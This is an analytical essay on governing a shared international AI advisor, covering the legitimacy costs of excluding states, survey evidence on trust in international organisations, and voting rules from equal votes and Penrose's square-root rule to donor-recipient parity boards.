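Calling the advisor a global public good would commit its owners to less than calling it common heritage. Economists define a public good as something, such as a cleaner atmosphere, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. An advisor meets the first condition fairly well, since answering Chad's question takes nothing from Britain except some computing time. It fails the second, because the owner can close an account. An advisor would therefore become a public good only if its owners decided to let everyone in. The label, like the "international public good" of Chinese officials, is compatible with giving everyone access and outsiders no votes.

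A trust would give outsiders more. In a trust, one party holds property and must use it for somebody else's benefit. The founders could pay for the advisor, hold it as trustees and accept a duty to run it for all countries, and nobody would have to show that humanity already owned it. Under ordinary trust law the beneficiaries don't manage the property, but they can demand accounts and sue a trustee who breaks the terms.

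States have tried holding things in trust for others, with poor results when the beneficiaries could not enforce the terms. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, as part of a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa extended its racial laws there. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice in 1960. Six years later the judges divided equally, and the president's casting vote decided that the two states had no legal right or interest in how South Africa carried out the mandate. Namibia became independent only in 1990. If an advisor's founders promised to hold it for everyone, a rice-importing state could enforce that promise only if the treaty named a court and gave the state the right to sue there.

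## What exclusion costs in legitimacy

Excluding outsiders could hurt the founders even if the founders rejected every claim the outsiders made. If other governments and their citizens believed, even mistakenly, that the consortium had no right to run the advisor, they might disbelieve its answers, ignore its rules or refuse to help it.

### The right to decide and the belief in it

Erman and Furendal use "legitimacy" in the normative sense, to mean the right to decide. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate if people believe it uses its power appropriately. A consortium of nine states might have no right to decide for Ghana, but Ghanaians might still think well of it because its vaccines worked. The arguments about affected and subjected people concern the normative sense. Exclusion does harm mainly by weakening legitimacy in the sociological sense, because people act on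 what they believe.

Legitimacy of either kind can come from participation, procedure or results. Suppose the consortium is setting its rules on rice questions. Importing states participate if they vote on the rules. Even without giving them a vote, members could follow a good procedure by publishing the rules and applying them equally to every government that asks. Members could also do neither and justify the rules by their results, such as fewer hungry people. Writing about the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf similarly distinguished participation by the people from solving problems for them. Many scholars treat participation as part of procedure, but the distinction is useful here because a consortium could be open and impartial without admitting outsiders.

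### How distrust could hurt the consortium

The argument that exclusion is costly has four steps:

1. Outsiders know that they have no part in running the advisor.
2. They trust it less for that reason.
3. Some of them act on their distrust. They disregard its advice, break the consortium's rules, withhold minerals, data or sites, or back a competitor.
4. These actions do enough damage for the members to care.

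The harm most specific to an advisor is that excluded governments may disregard its advice. Suppose the consortium publishes a forecast that rice stocks will last until the next harvest. Importing governments that trust the forecast can buy as usual, but if they suspect that exporters influenced it, they may buy early and push up the price for everyone, including consumers in member states. Panic buying by importers, notably the Philippines, helped drive up rice prices in 2008.

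Rule-breaking is a smaller worry, because few states outside the founding group could afford to break Forethought's rule against training frontier models. Whether the rule holds depends on the few that could, such as China, France and India.

Most outsiders would also have little they could withhold to win a seat. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because the chip industry depends on them, and it puts all the project's data centres on founders' territory. The main exception is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Some poorer states do control important minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports for months in 2025 and then set quotas. But it did so to raise the price, whereas a state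 that withheld minerals to win a seat would lose income.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratories, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. This is the best example I know of a poorer state withholding something to change an institution. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, and in 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that use the system contribute money and promise a share of vaccines or other supplies. Indonesia already had a vote in the organisation, so its complaint was more about benefits than about having a say. The owners of an advisory AI might face similar pressure from a country whose disease records exist nowhere else.

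This argument favors the states that can do the most damage. A consortium that feared the consequences of exclusion would try to satisfy India long before Chad, whose distrust would do it almost no harm.

### What the survey experiments found

The evidence that people trust exclusive bodies less comes mostly from survey experiments. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. A control group rated its confidence in the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund from 0 to 10. Before giving their rating, other groups, chosen at random, read a vignette, a sentence crediting the organisation with one good quality, such as holding its meetings in public, solving problems effectively or giving countries an equal say.

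All six qualities raised confidence, from 0.256 points for an equal say to 0.528 for good effects on democracy within countries. The largest effect was about as big as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed the UN's work on security, its work on climate and the IMF separately, an equal say had no statistically significant effect for any of them. These samples were smaller and could have hidden a modest effect. The vignettes also contained only praise, and people react more strongly to criticism. Still, the results give little reason to expect unequal votes to cause public outrage.

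Other work suggests that exclusion does matter. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations giving major states a special say lose perceived legitimacy. They also applied the six vignettes to seven organisations, including regional ones. More of the qualities mattered to people in the Philippines and the United States than to people in Germany and South Africa. Because the two developing countries, the Philippines and South Africa, differed, neither can represent the Global South as a whole.

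The next chapter of their book, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, describes an experiment from May 2019 with about 2,000 people each in Germany and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented organisations whose features varied at random, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. The table gives the average effect of changing one feature.

| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
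|---|---|---|
| Only powerful countries have a say → citizens have a say | +0.554 | +0.634 |
| Information about decisions is confidential → public | +0.457 | +0.457 |
| Benefits some countries more → benefits all equally | +0.316 | +0.374 |
| Solves few important problems → solves most | +0.293 | +0.393 |
| Limited power over members → extensive power | −0.221 | −0.182 |

Replacing rule by the powerful with a say for citizens raised confidence more than solving most problems did. Seating a few excluded governments in a consortium would not give citizens as much of a say, so it may not raise confidence as much. But both countries are founders in Forethought's plan, and people there disliked a club of the powerful even though their own country would probably belong to it. An exclusive consortium might therefore lose some support at home.

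Good results could make up for the legitimacy lost through exclusion if the effects add together. An organisation run only by the powerful that solved most problems and benefited all countries equally would gain 0.609 points in the United States and 0.767 in Germany, more than it lost by giving citizens no say. I calculated these gains from average effects, and the chapter does not test whether good results make people mind exclusion less. Still, the findings support founders who want to offer benefits in place of votes.

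Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in *Who performs better?*, compared survey ratings of 49 international organisations. Legitimacy ratings were higher for regional bodies than for global ones, and higher where non-state actors such as charities had access to decisions. Independent secretariats were associated with higher ratings for solving problems. Apart from deliberation among diplomats, the features that helped legitimacy were mostly different from those that helped effectiveness. Regional bodies exclude most of the world's states, so exclusion alone does not seem to ruin an organisation's legitimacy. One likely reason is that regional bodies mainly govern their own members. That would not be true of a consortium that decided which countries anywhere could train powerful AI.

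### From a climate body to an advisor

None of these experiments asked about AI or put participants in the position of a non-member. The Philippines and South Africa belong to both the UN and the IMF, so people there were rating organisations in which their governments had votes. The experiments show that information about who decides can change opinions, but they do not show how Filipinos would regard a body that had refused their country a vote.

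It is also unclear which of the tested organisations an advisor most resembles. Five of the six qualities mattered for the IMF, two for the UN's security work and none for its climate work. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power, and the climate body has very little. If so, people might not care much who controlled an advisor that only answered questions. They might judge it more like the IMF if the consortium also cut off trade with countries that broke its rules. But the climate result has other possible explanations. The survey took place less than a year after the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have had firm opinions about the UN's climate work.

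A vignette also measures confidence right after someone reads a sentence, whereas most people would hear about the consortium from politicians, journalists and campaigners. In *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg tested such messages on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than those from international organisations themselves, and negative messages had more effect than positive ones. An excluded government that attacked the consortium would thus have an advantage over the consortium's own press office.

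Politicians who attack an institution may still work with it. In 2010 Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the G20 a "self-appointed group" without international legitimacy. Norway has since attended G20 summits as a guest.

Opinion polls cannot yet fill these gaps. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, another chapter of the same book, identifies the World Values Survey as the only cross-national dataset with global reach on citizens' views of international organisations. Apart from the UN, the survey covers almost only regional ones. A poll in Nairobi or Dhaka about a shared advisor would also have to describe an institution that does not exist, so the answers would depend heavily on the description.

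### Whether fair procedures bring compliance

The evidence that distrust leads to action is weaker. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, an unfinished working paper, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) asked officials at 35 organisations whether member states would comply with the rules of an invented one. They varied whether a few powerful members dominated its decisions or every member could take part. They also varied how it monitored members, whether it punished violators with economic sanctions or only by naming and shaming them, and whether outside experts helped its staff produce knowledge.

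On a scale from −2 to 2, the answers of 978 officials were 0.145 points higher when all members could take part and 0.170 higher with economic sanctions. Better monitoring and outside experts made no statistically significant difference. Together, the four features explained less than 1% of the variation in answers. When Tokhi and colleagues left out officials who answered "don't know", the effect of fair decisions fell to 0.083 on the original four-point scale and was only just significant at the weakest level normally used.

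Only 8.4% of the officials Tokhi and colleagues invited responded to their survey, which measured officials' expectations, not states' behaviour. Tokhi and colleagues call it "folk wisdom" that legitimacy brings compliance, and an official who accepted that wisdom would predict more compliance with a fair organisation whether or not the prediction was true. They present their result as a challenge to the sociologist Renate Mayntz, who thinks scholars easily overestimate the role of legitimacy in compliance, but only a record of what states did could settle that dispute. The officials were also judging how members would behave, so their answers may not apply to non-members, which have made no commitment to comply.

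The result about outside experts gives founders a reason to doubt that the advisor's expertise will win over sceptics. It is only weak evidence, because the experiment varied who produced the knowledge but not its quality.

### The case for a small founding group

Forethought calls the founding group it proposes "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one state from making all the decisions. Most states would also have no vote in an American or private project, so their exclusion counts against the small consortium only if a more inclusive one could exist. Forethought expects its plan to be more legitimate than a project run by the United States alone but less legitimate than one run by the UN.

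Forethought sees several advantages in the project over the UN. The project would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. A small group could also reach agreement faster, which matters because Forethought wants the project far enough ahead of competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. Every extra government adds bureaucracy and makes it harder to stop spies from stealing the model. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have arrangements for sharing secrets.

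Forethought also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one of them. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so relying on the typical leader in a group is safer than relying on a single leader chosen at random. Each country would also fear domination by the others and demand checks. I think this is a good argument for giving control to more than one state. A UN project could be worse for the citizens of authoritarian countries if it gave their governments real power over the advisor than if it excluded those governments.

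But the argument about authoritarian governments does not support Forethought's proposed membership rules. They invite China, an authoritarian state, to buy voting shares, while a poor democracy such as Ghana could afford almost none. The fear of domination that leads members to demand checks should also be strongest among non-members, who have the least protection.

Speed and security justify restricting some decisions more than others. Engineers responding to a theft of the model cannot wait to consult 193 governments. But members would have time to consult non-members on the refusal rules, and representatives of importing states could vote on them without seeing the model or any member's questions. They might leak a draft rule, but that would do far less damage than theft of the model.

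The feasibility argument is hardest to test, because it predicts what the United States would accept. Forethought suggests that, besides withholding chipmaking machines, other countries could threaten to close their markets to American AI products, ban their citizens from working on American projects or even attack data centres. It considers many of these threats unlikely today but more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was near. A state like Chad could credibly make few of them.

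A small group of governments might also produce worse results. *Beyond institutional design*, which combines government evaluations of international organisations with a survey of their staff, finds that organisations perform better when they can make policy independently of states, which tend to pursue their national interests. Formal rules cannot guarantee this independence. It comes partly from alliances with other bodies, above and below the level of the state, and partly from the technical complexity of the work. The staff of a shared advisory AI might gain some independence because few ministers would understand the system. Ties to outside scientists and relief agencies might also help, though adding more governments would not necessarily do so.

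### When outsiders cannot judge the advice

Good results can make up for exclusion only if outsiders can recognise them. In the experiments, researchers simply told participants that an organisation solved most problems. Nobody could so easily establish that an advisor was giving good advice if it knew more than any human expert.

Outsiders can sometimes check an institution's advice for themselves. Weather services around the world use forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, though most of the countries they serve have no vote in it. They can compare each forecast with the weather that follows, and forecasters publish comparisons of their accuracy. If the advisor published short-term forecasts of harvests or prices, it could earn trust in a similar way.

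Even then, outsiders would need many forecasts to detect a bias, and a government deciding whether to buy rice this month has only one. If the advisor is accurate, about 70 of every 100 events it gives a 70% probability will happen. Suppose a bias in its answers on rice supplies means that only 60 do. An importing state that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 136 of these 70% forecasts, with known outcomes, to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

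Even this test would be impossible for much of the advice. If the advisor recommends one vaccine programme over another, nobody sees what the rejected programme would have achieved. Its answer may be accurate even if it leaves out an option that would have helped importers. Exporters would probably keep their questions to the advisor secret, and importers would notice only that prices had risen.

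Tokhi and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people who are unsure about outcomes treat a fair procedure as a sign that the decision-makers are trustworthy. If governments reason similarly, exclusion would damage the consortium's legitimacy most on questions where it could not prove that its advice was good. The founders could not then rely on results alone, though they might not need to offer excluded states votes.

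Members could let auditors chosen by non-members put test questions to the advisor and compare its answers with those it gives to members. This would reveal a bias much faster than waiting for harvests, because the auditors could ask the same question many times, changing only the country's name. But members would have to let the auditors see real answers, and they would be least willing to do so for the questions that matter most to outsiders, such as how to restrict food exports or win a war.

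## One state one vote, population weights and contribution weights compared

Founders who gave outsiders a vote would have to decide how many votes each state gets. International bodies have mostly given every state the same number of votes, or given more to states that have more people or contribute more money. Several well-known bodies combine these rules.

In the UN General Assembly each of the 193 member states has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the states voting, and important ones, such as those on the budget, need two-thirds. The reasoning is that no state has authority over another, so none should have more votes.

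Population weights base each state's votes on how many people it has. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues that a typical international decision affects more people in a larger state. No major global body allots votes purely by population, but the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote on laws, uses a population test. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the states support it and those states contain at least 65% of the Union's people. It also passes, whatever the populations, if no more than three states fail to support it (*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, 2018).

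Contribution weights tie a state's votes to the money it provides. At the World Bank, a state's votes depend mainly on how many of the Bank's shares it holds, on the reasoning that those who provide the capital should control its use. Most decisions need a simple majority, but amendments to the founding articles need 85% of the vote, so the United States can block them alone with about 16%.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also weights votes by money, but softens the effect with basic votes, an equal allotment for every member. Basic votes made up about 11% of all votes when the IMF began. The allotment stayed fixed while the money-based votes grew, so the share of basic votes fell to about 2% before a reform agreed in 2008 set it at about 5.5%. A consortium that wanted basic votes to keep their weight would do better to fix them as a percentage of all votes.

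### Equal states or equal people

At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto by attacking equal votes. He said an equal vote would give each citizen of Iceland the voting power of 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, the Senegalese head of UNESCO, argued in 1978 that states, not Americans, Chinese or Seychellois, vote in the Assembly, and that all states are equal in law. Payton (2010) quotes both men in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* and points out a weakness in Romulo's case. If population justified extra votes, India, Indonesia and Brazil should have had more than Britain or France, which got vetoes.

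Each principle gives odd results on its own. The 97 least populous UN members form a majority in the General Assembly but have less than 5% of the world's people. If votes were weighted by population, the seven most populous states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could outvote the other 186. Most of those seven belong to the Global South, but a small island state would have no more reason to trust them than to trust the G7.

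### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose showed that votes in proportion to population would give people unequal influence. He was thinking about how to divide votes in the new General Assembly.

A citizen can change an international decision only if two things happen. The citizen's own vote must decide what their government does, and the government's vote must then decide the result in the council. Suppose the other citizens vote by tossing coins. In a country with *N* voters, the chance that they split evenly and leave one citizen to decide is about

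√(2/(π*N*))

A voter's chance of deciding the outcome is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million, so a hundredfold increase in voters cuts the chance only tenfold. If the larger country also had a hundred times as much power in the council, each of its citizens would have ten times the influence of a citizen in the smaller one. Citizens have equal influence when each country's power in the council is proportional to the square root of its population. India has about 5,200 times as many people as Barbados, so this rule would give it about 72 times the power.

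A country's voting power depends on the threshold for a decision as well as its number of votes. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives the example of the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg seemed to be treated generously, since it had a quarter of Germany's votes with a tiny fraction of its population. But because every other state had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference in reaching 12, so it had no voting power.

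To avoid such accidents, Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed giving each EU state votes in proportion to the square root of its population and requiring 62% of all votes to pass a decision. At about that threshold, each state's share of voting power nearly matches its share of the votes. The plan became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, after their university in Kraków. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) recounts how Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for it under the slogan "the square root or death" at the EU's 2007 summit.

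The weakest part of Penrose's argument is the assumption that people vote independently, as if tossing coins. People in one country share news, parties and economic shocks, so they tend to lean the same way. Andrew Gelman and colleagues found that winning margins in American and European elections shrink with the size of the electorate much more slowly than coin tosses would imply, according to *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (2022). In the extreme case where everyone in a country votes alike, equal influence would require weights proportional to population. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* covers both independent and unanimous voting with one formula, in which a state's fair weight is the expected margin of a vote among its people.

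For an advisor, the right weight could therefore depend on the question. Nearly all people in a rice-importing country might agree that the advisor shouldn't help exporters cut off their supply, but split evenly over the advisor's budget. Penrose also assumed that a government votes as most of its people wish, which is often untrue in dictatorships.

### Ten states under five rules

The figures below cover ten states that might share an advisor. Population and output (GDP at market exchange rates) are rounded from UN and IMF estimates for 2025. The compute figures for the United States and China come from the KAIST *Blueprint*. Those for the other eight are rough guesses, but they don't affect any state's power, because the United States would have at least 75% of the votes however the rest was divided.

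| State | Population (millions) | Output ($ trillion) | AI compute (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 4.1 | 1 |
| China | 1,416 | 19.4 | 15 |
| United States | 347 | 30.6 | 75 |
| Nigeria | 238 | 0.3 | near 0 |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.3 | near 0 |
| Japan | 123 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Philippines | 117 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| Germany | 84 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Chad | 21 | 0.02 | near 0 |
| Barbados | 0.28 | 0.01 | near 0 |

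Each cell in the next table gives a state's percentage of the votes, followed by its Banzhaf index, also as a percentage. The index is the measure of voting power used earlier for Forethought's plan. The calculation assumes that decisions need more than half of the votes, that states vote independently, and that every combination of states is equally likely. It also assumes that each state contributes in proportion to its economic output.

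| State | Equal votes | Population | Square root of population | Output | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10 / 10 | 36 / 30 | 24 / 24 | 6 / 7 | 1 / 0 |
| China | 10 / 10 | 35 / 23 | 23 / 24 | 29 / 7 | 16 / 0 |
| United States | 10 / 10 | 9 / 17 | 12 / 13 | 46 / 67 | 79 / 100 |
| Nigeria | 10 / 10 | 6 / 9 | 10 / 9 | <1 / 0 | <1 / 0 |
| Brazil | 10 / 10 | 5 / 8 | 9 / 9 | 3 / 2 | <1 / 0 |
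| Japan | 10 / 10 | 3 / 4 | 7 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 2 / 0 |
| Philippines | 10 / 10 | 3 / 4 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 2 | <1 / 0 |
| Germany | 10 / 10 | 2 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 7 | 2 / 0 |
| Chad | 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | <1 / 0 | <1 / 0 |
| Barbados | 10 / 10 | <1 / 0 | <1 / <1 | <1 / 0 | <1 / 0 |

Under output weights, China has 29% of the votes but no more power than India, which has 6%. The United States can pass a proposal with the support of any one of China, India, Japan or Germany. To outvote the United States, all four would have to vote together and win over Brazil or the Philippines.

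Raising the required majority to two-thirds doesn't change any state's share of power under equal votes or compute weights. Under output weights, the United States' share falls from 67% to 47% and China's rises from 7% to 39%. The United States can still block any decision, but it now needs nearly all the other states to pass one without China. Under population weights, India and China each hold more than a third of the votes, so either can block a decision and together they can pass one. They split all the power equally, leaving the other eight states with none. The square-root rule is the steadiest of the unequal rules, since every state's power stays within two percentage points of its voting share at both thresholds.

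Basic votes on the IMF's scale would barely help the poorest members. If the ten states shared 5.5% of the votes equally, divided the rest in proportion to output, and decided by simple majority, the United States would have 65% of the power, Nigeria 0.9%, and Chad and Barbados 0.3% each.

The EU's test gives them much more power. India and China would have about 16% of the power each, and the other eight states about 9% each, so the United States would have exactly as much as Barbados. Most of this comes from the clause that lets a proposal pass if no more than three states fail to support it. Three is a small minority of the EU's 27 members but nearly a third of ten. Without the clause, India and China could each block any decision, because the other nine states together have just under 65% of the population. Their power would rise to 27% each, and everyone else's would fall to 6%.

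A group of ten also exaggerates what India and China would gain from population weights. The two countries have 72% of the group's population but about 35% of the world's. The small differences in the table depend on rounded data. Nigeria's zero under output weights, for instance, could become a point or two if its economy were slightly larger.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

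The size of the majority required matters as much as the division of votes. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the American law professors Posner and Sykes see the choice of majority as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and concessions it takes to get enough states to agree, and they rise with the majority required. Exploitation costs are the losses of outvoted states, and they fall as the required majority rises because fewer states can be outvoted.

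The ten-state group shows the trade-off under equal votes, if each state is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it.

| Votes needed | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that it passes against a given state's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (more than half) | 38% | 13% |
| 7 of 10 (two-thirds) | 17% | 4% |
| 10 of 10 (unanimity) | 0.1% | 0% |

Real proposals pass more often than this because their sponsors bargain for support before the vote, but the pattern is the same, and no majority keeps both costs low. Posner and Sykes expect groups with similar interests to accept smaller majorities, since their members have less to fear from one another. By that reasoning, nine close allies could run an advisor by simple majority, while a consortium that included India and the countries that buy its rice would want a larger majority.

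Posner and Sykes think quadratic voting could in theory avoid the trade-off. A state would pay the square of the number of votes it wants, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A state that cares intensely can outvote several that hardly care, but each extra vote costs it more than the last. Posner and Sykes admit that the idea may be too unusual for any body to adopt soon. If states paid in money, rich states could buy votes more easily than poor states that cared just as much, so a consortium would have to give every member an equal budget of voting credits.

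Maggi and Morelli (2003) give another reason why states often choose unanimity. International bodies usually cannot force members to carry out a decision, so a state that loses a vote may simply ignore it. In their economic model, unanimity is best under a wide range of conditions for this reason. An advisor's operators, however, could apply a refusal rule to every member's questions, whether or not that member had voted for it. Majority voting might therefore work better for an advisor than for a fishing treaty, for example. Majority voting would fail if the advisor's machines were all in one state that could order the operators to disregard the vote.

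States that expect to be outvoted can also ask for an exit clause. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states. An exit clause would help a state that had invested in the advisor if it could withdraw its money, but it would do little for a rice importer, because exporters could still ask the advisor about rice after the importer left the consortium.

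### What states have chosen

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. By Forethought's count of their data, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Blake and Payton recorded only the main rule of each organisation's highest body, so the count misses combinations of rules such as the EU's.

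Most bodies with weighted voting depend on the resources of a few members. In the statistical model, being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being an organisation for a commodity such as tin or coffee raised it by 30. Having a major power among the founders added only 8 points. Large membership lowered the probability, and organisations with more than 40 founders and none of these features had a better than 90% chance of majority voting.

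A consortium that pooled hundreds of billions of dollars would resemble a bank more than a UN agency, so the pattern suggests that its founders would choose weighted votes. They would not have to, because no organisation in the data shares an AI, and the pattern reflects what powerful founders have usually obtained rather than what worked best.

Formal voting rules also matter less than they appear to, because many bodies rarely vote. According to Payton, about three-quarters of General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote. At the IMF, the chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of counting votes. Payton argues that states negotiate with the likely result of a vote in mind, and that the side that expects to lose prefers consensus. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, developing states were the majority and wanted majority voting. The United States,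 the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community could refuse to join the treaty, and they won an agreement not to vote until every effort at consensus had failed.

By the mid-1970s, voting rules had become one of the main disputes between rich and poor states. Decolonisation raised UN membership from 51 in 1945 to 144 in 1975, and the new members could win decisions in bodies where each state had one vote. In the World Bank and the IMF, they had little say over loans they needed. In 1964 they gained UNCTAD, a UN trade body in which states organised into political blocs. In 1974 the General Assembly called for fairer voting in the Bank and the Fund, and adopted a charter declaring that all states had the right to take part "fully and effectively" in international economic decisions.

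Developing states had good reason to see weighted voting as a way for former colonial powers to keep control, but according to Forethought, some supported it in development banks and commodity agreements. A coffee exporter, for example, benefits when votes are weighted by coffee exports. Payton assumes that developing states would prefer weights in their own favour, then equal votes, then consensus, and lastly weights that favour rich states. Population weights would suit India but do little for most other developing states, which helps explain why equal votes were the demand they could unite behind.

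### Fitting the rule to the decision

A consortium could use different rules for different decisions, as the IMF does by requiring 70% of votes for some and 85% for others.

The case for votes that do not depend on money is strongest for rules on what the advisor should refuse, because the people who stand to lose may have contributed nothing. Suppose the ten states vote on whether the advisor should refuse to help design food export restrictions. India, the United States and Brazil, which all export rice, want it to answer, and the other seven want it to refuse. The result depends on how the states allot votes and, as with the Seabed Authority's mining plans, on the default, which here is whether the advisor answers or refuses if the vote doesn't settle the question.

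| Rule | Votes for refusal | If it answers unless more than half vote to refuse | If it refuses unless two-thirds vote to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 70% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Population | 49.7% | Answers | Refuses |
| Square root of population | 55.5% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Output | 44% | Answers | Refuses |
| Compute | 20% | Answers | Answers |

Refusal by default protects the importers under four of the five rules, even output weights. Importers with little hope of winning more votes might therefore do better to argue for this default. Founders might also accept it more easily, because it leaves their voting shares alone. But if it covered every question, a minority could hold up advice on vaccines or earthquakes to win concessions elsewhere. The consortium could limit it to a short list of subjects, such as food exports and attacks on other states.

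If members wanted the voting rule itself to protect outsiders, a double test like the EU's would suit these subjects better than equal votes or population weights alone. It stops a few populous states from deciding for everyone and many tiny ones from outvoting most of the world's people. Its percentages would need to fit the membership, as the three-state clause's effect on a group of ten shows. The test would also suit decisions about publishing answers, where importers and exporters would divide in much the same way.

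The case for weighting votes by contribution is strongest for the budget, because payers can withhold their money if others outvote them. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which threatened to cut the American share of the UN budget from 25% to 20% unless budget votes were weighted by contribution. The UN kept equal votes, but a year later it agreed that the committee reviewing the budget should work by consensus, which gave large contributors an informal veto. Contributors to a shared advisor could weight budget votes by contribution from the start, with a threshold high enough that the largest contributor could not pass a budget alone. ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, gives about 45% of the votes to the European Union and about 10% to each other member, but it requires unanimity for the budget and any change in cost-sharing.

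Money could still affect the refusal rules through the budget. A majority of payers that disliked the refusals could cut funding for the staff who enforce the rules. The consortium could prevent this by protecting a fixed part of the budget that members could change only through the voting system used for the refusal rules.

An emergency shutdown of the advisor should need only a few votes, because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken delay. Each state might have one vote, so that a small state's warning counts, and any three or four states might have the right to suspend the advisor for a week. Restarting it sooner could require a two-thirds vote. States could use suspensions to bargain over something else, so the rules might limit how often any state could call for one.

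Admitting a new member affects everyone's power, sometimes in ways that few would notice. Luxembourg's voting power in the European Community was zero until 1973, when Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined and the members gave Luxembourg a second vote. Under contribution weights, existing members could dilute a small state's votes by admitting a rich state. Requiring a two-thirds majority of states for admissions would give smaller members some protection, whichever rule the consortium used for its other decisions.

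## Boards split equally between donors and recipients

Donors can outvote borrowers at the World Bank, and poorer states can outvote richer ones in the UN General Assembly. Since 1990, governments have created several funds designed to prevent both. Some have a parity board, on which contributors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats. Others require a double majority, so a decision must win a majority in two separate counts, for example among donors and among recipients. A consortium could use either method to give power to states that had contributed nothing.

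### How each fund counts the two sides

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries. Its bylaws (2022) give 20 board members one vote each. Eight representatives of donors, one of private foundations and one of business make up half the board. Seven representatives of developing countries, two of non-governmental organisations and one of communities living with the diseases make up the other half. If the board cannot agree, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each half.

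The Global Environment Facility, which makes grants for nature, climate and pollution projects, has a 32-member Council. Most members represent a constituency, a group of countries that share a seat. Recipient countries hold 18 seats and mainly non-recipient countries hold 14. Under the amended text of the founding Instrument (Global Environment Facility, 2023), each member in a formal vote casts the votes of the countries it represents, rather than one vote per seat. A proposal needs the support of 60% of all participating countries, and its supporters must also have provided 60% of all contributions since the start.

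Three other funds divide their boards between developed and developing countries. The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, set up in 2023, is meant for countries that suffer climate disasters. The boards of all five funds vote only if they fail to reach consensus.

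| Fund | Voting seats | Needed if consensus fails | Who can block, if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 10 donor side, 10 recipient side | Two-thirds of each half | Four members of either half |
| Global Environment Facility | 14 developed, 16 developing, 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | Countries with more than 40% by either count |
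| Green Climate Fund | 12 developed, 12 developing | Four-fifths of members voting, with fewer than four against in either half | Four members of the same half, or any five |
| Multilateral Fund | 7 developed, 7 developing | Two-thirds of members voting, with a majority of each half | Four members of the same half, or any five |
| Loss and Damage fund | 12 developed, 14 developing | Four-fifths of members voting | Any six |

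Developing countries have a majority of 14 votes on the Loss and Damage board but cannot pass a decision alone, because that takes 21. The board of the Pandemic Fund, which governments set up at the World Bank in 2022, has nine seats for contributing governments, nine for potential recipient governments, two for civil society and one for foundations.

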